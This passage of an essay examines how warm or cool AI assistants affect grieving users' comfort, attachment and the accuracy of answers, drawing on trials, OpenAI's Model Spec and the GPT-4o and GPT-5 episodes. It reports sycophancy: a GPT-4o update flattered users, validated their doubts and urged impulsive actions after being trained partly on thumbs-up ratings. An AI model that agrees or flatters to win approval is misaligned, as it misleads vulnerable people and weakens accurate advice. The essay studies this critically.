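| Rating | Relationship-seeking rather than cold | Emotional topics rather than politics |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | no reliable difference | −4.3 |
| Felt understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
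| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable disclosing personal matters | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

Tone had its largest effects on how people saw the model, and it affected reliance less than the topic did. Ruth will be writing about her father whatever tone the assistant takes, so a cool tone might reduce her reliance only a little. The reliance score combined acting on the model's advice or information with wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, so it can't separate the effects on each.

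The relationship-seeking versions also made people 6 points sadder when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, while people enjoyed these versions less. People first rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging and the cold ones slightly more so.

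Across the whole trial, 23% of people wanted the model more over time while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, the estimate was one more for every 11. The pattern comes from ratings of enjoyment and sadness and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

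Attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking version of the model, and people liked the most relationship-seeking one less. At the end of the trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their model, and 44% did. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People felt better immediately after talking to them, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who had discussed emotional subjects ended with very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed politics.

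A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation with a model. A month later, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to their wish for AI companionship. One warm reply on the night of a death is therefore unlikely to leave someone dependent on an assistant. Any such effect seems to depend on repeated conversations, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many.

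### Agreement can look like warmth

People may also keep returning to an assistant because it takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) separated this from tone. Their assistants had the same instructions on tone and style, but one affirmed users' views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal subjects with one of these assistants every other day or had no assistant.

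Users of the affirming assistant felt more understood than users of the neutral assistant and said they were more likely to act on the advice they received. They still usually preferred to take a problem to close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people.

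In another of the experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an affirming or neutral assistant and then thought about taking it to someone they trusted. Those who talked to the affirming assistant were more likely to feel they had talked about the problem enough, and expected to have to work harder to make the other person understand. Both effects were small, but they could matter to someone like Ruth. If an assistant readily agrees that nobody could have known her father would die that night, she might not ring her brother, who could have told her that he had gone home too.

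Training a model to be warm also tends to make it more agreeable. A trial that compares warm and cool assistants without controlling for agreement could therefore mistake an effect of agreement for an effect of warmth. In this experiment, agreement changed people's social preferences even though the tone stayed the same. A warm assistant that gently disagreed with Ruth might have less of this effect, but nobody has tested that with mourners.

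### One blood test and thirty nights

A mourner who follows one piece of advice relies on an assistant differently from one who comes back every night. Tilly's owner has to decide once whether the other dog needs a blood test. The experiments suggest that tone will have little effect on this decision, and that the decision will depend more on whether the assistant seems to know about kidneys and on what the owner already wanted to do.

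Tone could matter more than these experiments suggest, because participants had to see the answer before they could finish the study. A bereaved person hurt by a cold first reply might close the window and miss good advice further down. A sentence of sympathy could increase reliance by keeping them reading long enough to reach the facts.

Ruth's case is different if she writes to the assistant every night for a month. Evidence from Kirk and colleagues suggests that an assistant that behaves like a friend would make her somewhat more attached to it, as would talking about loss. A cooler assistant would probably weaken the attachment without preventing it. The two kinds of reliance can also reinforce each other, because someone who returns every night gives the assistant many more chances to advise her. An effect of tone too small to detect in a single experiment could then add up over many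 answers.

The long trials can't show how often a mourner would return by choice, because the researchers scheduled the conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the companion paper to the MIT trial, also reports that people received $100 for completing the trial. The closest available measures are the extra minutes people chose to spend and their stated wish for companionship later.

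Coming back every night isn't necessarily a bad sign. Ruth may write at two in the morning because everyone she could ring is asleep, and talk to her brother during the day. Dependence would look more like continuing to write when it no longer helps, or avoiding her brother because the assistant is easier to talk to, and a count of her visits wouldn't show the difference.

A cool tone might discourage the second pattern, but it could also drive a bereaved user away in the first week, when she has the most to ask. The trials lasted three or four weeks, and participants could leave without losing much. A widow or a grieving daughter may use an assistant for much longer, and might feel its withdrawal or a sudden change in its manner as another loss.

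## What have developers chosen, and what does each choice cost?

Developers have mostly chosen a warm tone with limits. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be friendly without flattering users, lying or pretending to have feelings. The company has found this hard. In April 2025 it withdrew a version that agreed with users too readily, and four months later users complained that a newer model was cold.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

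OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave, with examples of good and bad replies. In one example from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a user whose father died the year before is still having a hard time and thinks their friends are tired of hearing about it. In the good reply, the assistant expresses sympathy, tells the user it is natural to still be thinking about him, suggests some outlets for grief and offers to listen. In the bad reply, it tells the user that their friends probably are tired of hearing about it, and that they can either keep dwelling on the death or move forward.

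Both replies open with the same condolence, "I'm so sorry to hear about the loss of your dad." The second is bad because of the scolding that follows. A developer could not have fixed it by adding a sentence of sympathy to every reply about a death.

The good reply can also be criticized. The user made no request, yet the reply offers at least six suggestions, including a support group, a therapist, a journal and planting a tree. Language models already tend to give advice when people only want to talk, and an example like this could reinforce that tendency. OpenAI warns against "lapsing into therapy speak" elsewhere in the document.

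The example contains no painful fact, so it doesn't test the conflict in the case of Tilly, the dog who died of kidney disease. Two of OpenAI's honesty rules apply to that conflict. By default, the assistant must not tell even white lies to make someone feel better. When a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, OpenAI rejects the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry." The same rule excludes the falsely reassuring reply about Tilly. OpenAI also counts deliberately withholding information as lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding. Tilly's owner asked whether anyone could have saved her, so a warm reply that left out the benefit of earlier treatment would probably break that rule too.

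OpenAI marks down an accurate explanation of encryption for its dry tone and an accurate account of planetary orbits for its detachment, so it would presumably also mark down a cool reply about a dog's death. But the company wants only moderate warmth. By default, the assistant should sound like a colleague, not a close personal friend, which is much cooler than the best-friend style Oxford researchers used when they trained models to be warm.

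OpenAI doesn't want its assistant to pretend to have feelings or to flatly deny having them. In one example, a user mentions feeling sad and asks how the assistant is doing. OpenAI rejects a joking complaint that cosmic rays have been getting the assistant down, because it pretends to have feelings. It also rejects a flat statement that the assistant is a language model without feelings, which it calls "not natural or empathetic". In the approved reply, the assistant says it is "chugging along as always" and turns back to the user. If someone asks directly whether it is conscious, it should treat the question as unsettled rather than answer yes or no. An assistant could probably follow this rule and still tell Tilly's owner that it doesn't grieve as a person would, since that leaves open whether it has any experience at all.

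A strict reader could call some of what OpenAI allows a pretence of feeling. The assistant may say that it cares about human well-being, and OpenAI approves of a reply in which it tells a user that a compliment "means a lot". The company evidently regards such remarks as pleasantries, which it allows where nobody is likely to take the assistant for a human. That condition isn't met with someone like the confused user who mistook a chatbot for their daughter.

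Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can also change the defaults. In one example, a company tells its customer-service assistant to use empathetic language when refusing refunds and to keep that instruction secret. OpenAI considers it a mistake for the assistant to reveal the instruction. A pet insurer could do the same when it rejects a claim for Tilly's treatment, and her owner couldn't know that the sympathy was company policy. This seems more troubling than a general-purpose assistant's "I'm so sorry", because people care whose side an adviser is on.

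OpenAI has since revised the document twice. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision added principles for teenage users. The August 2026 revision clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter to a mourner who wrongly believes she let her father suffocate.

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. When announcing a new version, Anthropic said it wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty and to show sensitivity when it handles real decisions. Honesty rules out false reassurance and sensitivity counts against bluntness, so together they support the warm and accurate reply about Tilly.

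A model may not behave as its developer's published aims describe. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow such aims, reports that significant gaps remain and gives OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o as an example.

### An update that pleased people too much

OpenAI wanted the update to make ChatGPT's personality "more intuitive and effective", according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

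OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them into impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions. The Oxford experiments left open whether an over-agreeable model would comfort a mourner who blames herself or agree with her. OpenAI's description suggests that it might well agree. If Ruth, who went home to sleep on the night her father died, had told that version of ChatGPT that she had abandoned him, it could have agreed with her in a friendly tone.

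The cause lay partly in the scores OpenAI uses to train its models. For this update, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Such ratings could be misleading after a death. Tilly's owner might press thumbs-up on reading that nothing would have given Tilly another day. If the second dog turned out months later to have failing kidneys, hardly anyone would go back to change the rating.

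Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although it did well in automated tests and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some of the testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and they didn't report sycophancy as such. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that might have revealed the cause. The company released the update because users liked it, and has since called that the wrong decision.

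People who knew the model well noticed a change in its tone, but the more serious change was in what it would agree to. This is one company's account of one episode, but it fits the laboratory finding that training that alters a model's manner can also alter its answers. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and treating personality problems as a reason to delay a launch. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than they had a year earlier.

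### A model that people found cold

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users made the opposite complaint about the standard version. *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (Çıtak, 2025) reported that the company had tried to make the model less sycophantic and offered four optional personalities, named Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Someone who wanted more sympathy could presumably have picked Listener.

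Users found GPT-5's answers shorter and less engaging than before, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025). They also complained that it was slower and allowed fewer messages, so their anger wasn't only about tone. Within about a week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised a warmer model and more control over its personality.

After hearing that GPT-5 "felt too formal", OpenAI then announced that it was adding small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". It reported that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Tom's Guide quotes the announcement in *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

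If those tests were sound, developers can make a model slightly warmer without making it more agreeable. But an opening such as "Great question" may do harm. It was part of the warm style in an experiment where people seemed more inclined to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. A change made for all conversations can also suit a particular one badly. For example, "Good question" would be a dreadful way to begin answering Ruth when she asks whether her father was suffocating.

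In April, user approval led OpenAI to release a model that was too agreeable. The company corrected that, but many of the same users then faced a model they found too cold, and their complaints led OpenAI to make it warmer in August. Both decisions followed what users liked, which is a reasonable guide to comfort but a poor guide to accuracy.

### When a familiar manner disappears

Some of the complaints about GPT-5 sounded like mourning. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied them alongside an earlier case involving the companion app Replika. In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after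 each change.

The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These are shares of posts, not people, and unhappy users have more reason to post. De Freitas also cautions that people on such forums tend to be heavy users, and that words like "depressed" are not a diagnosis. Both changes involved more than tone. Replika lost a function, and GPT-5 differed from its predecessor in speed and response length as well as warmth, so the study can't show how much distress a cooler tone alone causes. It does show that some people took a company's update as the loss of somebody they knew. Platformer's *Three big lessons from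 the GPT-5 backlash* noted at the time how strongly even users without delusions could become attached.

For a bereaved user, this gives warmth a drawback that can't be seen in any single reply. If Ruth writes to a warm assistant every night for two months and its manner then changes, she may feel another loss, for a reason that has nothing to do with her. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can give people a sense of security, but he sees a danger in how it exposes them to whatever the company does next.

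Between January and May 2026, OpenAI announced five updates that adjusted the tone or conversational style of ChatGPT's everyday models. The January update made the default personality more conversational, the February one made it "more measured and grounded", and one in March cut down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Someone whose husband died at New Year could have met five changes of manner before June, though each may well have been an improvement. OpenAI kept GPT-4o, which many users had found warmer, available in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, and published that date about two weeks beforehand.

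### Handing over the controls

OpenAI has also let users adjust the tone. In November 2025 it added styles called Professional, Candid and Quirky. The following month it added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported. Users can set warmth to More, Default or Less.

OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* tells users that they can "keep the same capabilities" and adjust only the "vibe". Laboratory tests give some reason to doubt this, because just instructing a model to be warm reduced its accuracy in several cases. However, those tests used older models and much more effusive instructions than a menu option probably contains. No known study has compared ChatGPT's error rates at the three settings.

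The warmth setting carries over from one chat to the next, which suits someone with stable preferences better than someone who is grieving. A man might turn warmth down in March because he is tired of cheerful remarks about his spreadsheets. If his wife dies in June and he asks the assistant whether he should have called the ambulance sooner, he may have forgotten that he changed the setting, and few people in his position would think to open a settings menu.

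### Five designs compared

A developer could make an assistant always warm or always cool, let it match the user's cues, have it ask what the user wants, or make tone a setting. No known experiment has compared all five. The table gives the likely gains and risks of each.

| Design | Comfort | Perceived honesty | Accuracy | Reliance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warm | Helps after a painful disclosure, gets in the way of paperwork | Some users doubt the sympathy | Tends to fall if developers train for warmth alone | Somewhat more attachment over weeks | Fair, but hardly any from mourners |
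| Always cool | Can hurt, especially in a first reply | Little sympathy to doubt | Held up well in tests | Less attachment, but some users may leave early | Fair on accuracy, thin on comfort |
| Match the user's cues | High if the assistant reads them correctly | Could look like mimicry | At risk when sadness triggers a warm style | Unknown | Thin |
| Ask what the user wants | Good for open-ended messages, irritating for plain questions | Probably good | Probably little effect | Unknown | Almost none |
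| Let the user set the tone | Good for steady preferences, poor for sudden loss | Users know why the tone is what it is | Depends on how the setting works | Some users may choose the style they get most attached to | Almost none |

Always being warm looks better if "warm" means one sentence of acknowledgement, which may earn nearly as much trust as a more effusive reply. The studies that found lower accuracy and stronger attachment tested models that behaved like close friends or sought a relationship. A developer who kept to one sentence might provide most of the comfort with fewer errors and less attachment, though nobody has compared the two levels of warmth on those measures.

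An assistant that is always cool is easiest to justify when people come with short practical questions, as on a website that explains how to register a death. It is riskier as a general-purpose assistant, because the same user goes to it for everything. People can also mind losing a cool assistant. In the four-week British trial, those who said goodbye to the coldest version were more likely to feel worse afterwards than those who said goodbye to warmer ones.

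Matching the user's cues seems to suit mourners, because their attention moves between the death and its practical consequences. OpenAI also took this direction with its January 2026 update, which was meant to make ChatGPT better at adapting its tone to the context. But cues about grief are unreliable. "My husband died on Friday. How do I cancel his phone contract?" could come from a woman who is numb, or from one on her ninth call of the day who wants to get it over with. A reply that begins "I'm sorry about your husband" and goes straight on to the contract would work for both.

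Matching could also make an assistant least reliable when it is comforting sad users. Warm-trained models lost extra accuracy when users expressed sadness, which is also the cue most likely to make a matching assistant turn warm. Training can reduce this danger, as small models that learned to vary their tone held to correct answers under pressure better than models that learned to be warm all the time. The experiment in which people preferred different styles for mild and life-or-death dilemmas also supports some kind of matching, but its conversations were about everyday stress.

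An assistant can ask users what they want instead of guessing. In OpenAI's Model Spec, the good reply to a user who mentions feeling lonely ends, "What would help you most right now?" OpenAI presents the reply as an example of warmth that doesn't escalate, but hasn't published a comparison with other replies to that user. Asking might work because GPT-5 was much better at holding back advice when told to listen, and the user's answer can supply that instruction.

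But the question has to come at the right moment. If Ruth asks whether her father was suffocating, the assistant should answer before it asks what kind of support she would like. Some people don't know what would help, and being asked every evening could become one more chore. The question is probably most useful in reply to messages that don't contain one, such as "It's three weeks today."

A tone setting is most useful to people who know what tone they want and want it consistently. A woman who can't bear to read "I'm so sorry" again could turn warmth down. People who asked for flat replies are also less likely to take them as indifference. But people choose a style for how it feels, and can't easily tell whether it makes the answers worse or makes them more attached to the assistant. They also can't stop the company from changing what the "More" setting does in the next update.

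In the most promising combination of these designs, the assistant is mildly warm by default, responds to clear cues, asks when the cues are unclear, and treats the user's setting as a limit on how much sympathy to express. This would be harder to build and test than any single design, and the case for it is inferred from evidence about other subjects. A mildly warm reply to everyone might work nearly as well.

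### Settling the facts before the tone

All five designs would be safer if a change of tone could never change an answer. OpenAI's rules partly require this. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the assistant may adjust its tone in response to hints, but that only an explicit instruction can override its default of telling the truth, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". So if Ruth writes in short, distraught fragments, the assistant may reply more gently without being asked, but it may not change what it tells her about her father's breathing because she is distressed.

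A stricter version would turn the rule into a procedure. The assistant first writes its answer as a bare list of claims. For Tilly's owner, the list has five:

1. Kidney disease has no cure.
2. Diet and medication can slow it.
3. Starting them a year earlier would probably have given Tilly more time.
4. The early signs are easy to mistake for ageing.
5. The other dog should have a blood test this month.

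The assistant then writes the reply in a suitable tone and checks it against the list for anything missing, added or weakened. The check should catch a reply that leaves out the blood test, or one that weakens "would probably have given" to "might conceivably have given". Some of OpenAI's models already write hidden reasoning before they reply, and could do the first step there.

If training a model to be warm also changes the content of its answers, this method's success depends on which model writes the list of facts. A model trained to be warm could get a fact wrong in the list, and a faithful rewording would keep the mistake. Developers could reduce that risk by having a model without such training write the list, and another model do the final check, seeing only the list and the reply.

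The Oxford experiments offer some indirect support, because GPT-4o seems to have kept most of the facts intact when it reworded the training replies. The problems appeared when models trained on those warm replies wrote their own answers. Rewording a finished answer therefore looks safer than training a model to be warm and letting it write from scratch. The support is limited because most of the replies were about ordinary subjects, which give a rewriter little reason to soften anything. A sentence like the third claim about Tilly is a harder test because there is more reason to soften it.

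A more basic limit is that choosing the facts takes some understanding of who is asking and why. When Ruth asks whether she let her father die alone, a bare list might read: she left at midnight, he died at four, nobody was with her when she heard, and nobody can say what he was aware of. Every item could be true and the list would still not address her question. It would also leave out the most useful thing the assistant could tell her, that the nurse on duty may remember how he was.

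Letting the assistant know could again lead it to leave things out to comfort the user, so developers would need a rule for what it may omit. OpenAI's definition of lying by omission would work fairly well. The assistant may leave out how kidney failure works if Tilly's owner hasn't asked, but it must mention the benefit of earlier treatment, because that changes the answer to the question.

### When the user may be in danger

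If a widow writes that she just wants to be with her husband, she may mean that she misses him, or that she is thinking of killing herself. The assistant should ask her which she means, in plain words, before it does anything else. It should do this even if it has been set to be less warm or was asked earlier to stick to the facts, and it should still give her a crisis number if she needs one.

The signs can also appear in a practical question. Someone who asks what to do with her late husband's leftover morphine is most likely clearing out a cupboard. The assistant can tell her to take it back to a pharmacy, and can also ask how she is coping. If she has mentioned not wanting to go on, the same question calls for a much more urgent reply.

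Putting safety first determines what a reply must contain, but tone still affects whether the person reads it and acts on it. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user in the United States who says that they have let everyone down and might kill themselves. The good reply acknowledges the pain, urges the person to reach someone they trust, and gives emergency and crisis contacts. In the first of three bad replies, the assistant cheerfully points out how much there is to live for. In the second, it says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject. The third includes a hotline but still fails, because the assistant first tells a person asking for help that it is not a therapist.

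In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with guidance from mental health experts so that it would recognise distress better, calm conversations down and direct people to crisis services where appropriate. In an addendum to the model's safety report, OpenAI compared this version with the one from mid-August. The score for handling mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926, and the score for emotional reliance from 0.507 to 0.976 (higher is better for both). These are the company's own tests, and they don't separate the effect of tone from that of content, but they suggest that a model's behaviour with vulnerable people can change greatly within two months without a new generation of model.

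Cautious assistants can refer mourners to hotlines unnecessarily, because mourners often say that they can't live without someone and most of them are not in danger. ChatGPT users who wanted to talk and got only a referral described the reply as cold. Asking a direct question first takes only a sentence and would spare many people an unnecessary referral. When someone says they have a plan or the means to carry it out, the assistant should give the hotline contacts immediately.

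### Is coldness a harm in itself?

People who think an assistant should never express feelings it may lack have other arguments besides literal honesty. A friend who offers Ruth support takes on an obligation, and she can reproach them if they don't answer the phone. An assistant takes on no such obligation, and the company behind it can change or retire it. The posts about GPT-5 and Replika show how painful that can be. A business can also secretly instruct an assistant to be sympathetic, so users can't tell whether its sympathy was designed out of consideration for them or for commercial reasons.

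Those who think coldness towards the bereaved is itself a harm can point to the user in OpenAI's example, who turned to an assistant because their friends seemed tired of the subject. A brusque reply would turn the user away again. When someone says that their father has died and the listener moves straight on to business, the silence comes across as indifference, and people still feel it when they know the listener is a machine. One woman who used ChatGPT for emotional support was hurt by a cold first reply, though she surely knew she wasn't writing to a person. On this view, a developer who removes all sympathy for the sake of honesty protects the assistant's record but harms the user.

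The two groups disagree most sharply about courtesies such as "I'm so sorry". The stricter group would have to decide whether avoiding a possible pretence justifies the hurt that omitting them can cause. For an adult who knows she is writing to an AI, it probably doesn't, because she is unlikely to be deceived and may well be hurt.

The objection to claimed feelings is much stronger when the assistant claims lasting attachment. In the Model Spec's example of a lonely user, OpenAI allows the assistant to say, "I'm here if you'd like to talk," but not that it is "always here for you" or that talking to the user makes it happy. An assistant can keep an offer to talk for as long as the conversation lasts. OpenAI should not let a model promise "always", because it can withdraw that model, as it did when it retired GPT-4o on about two weeks' notice.
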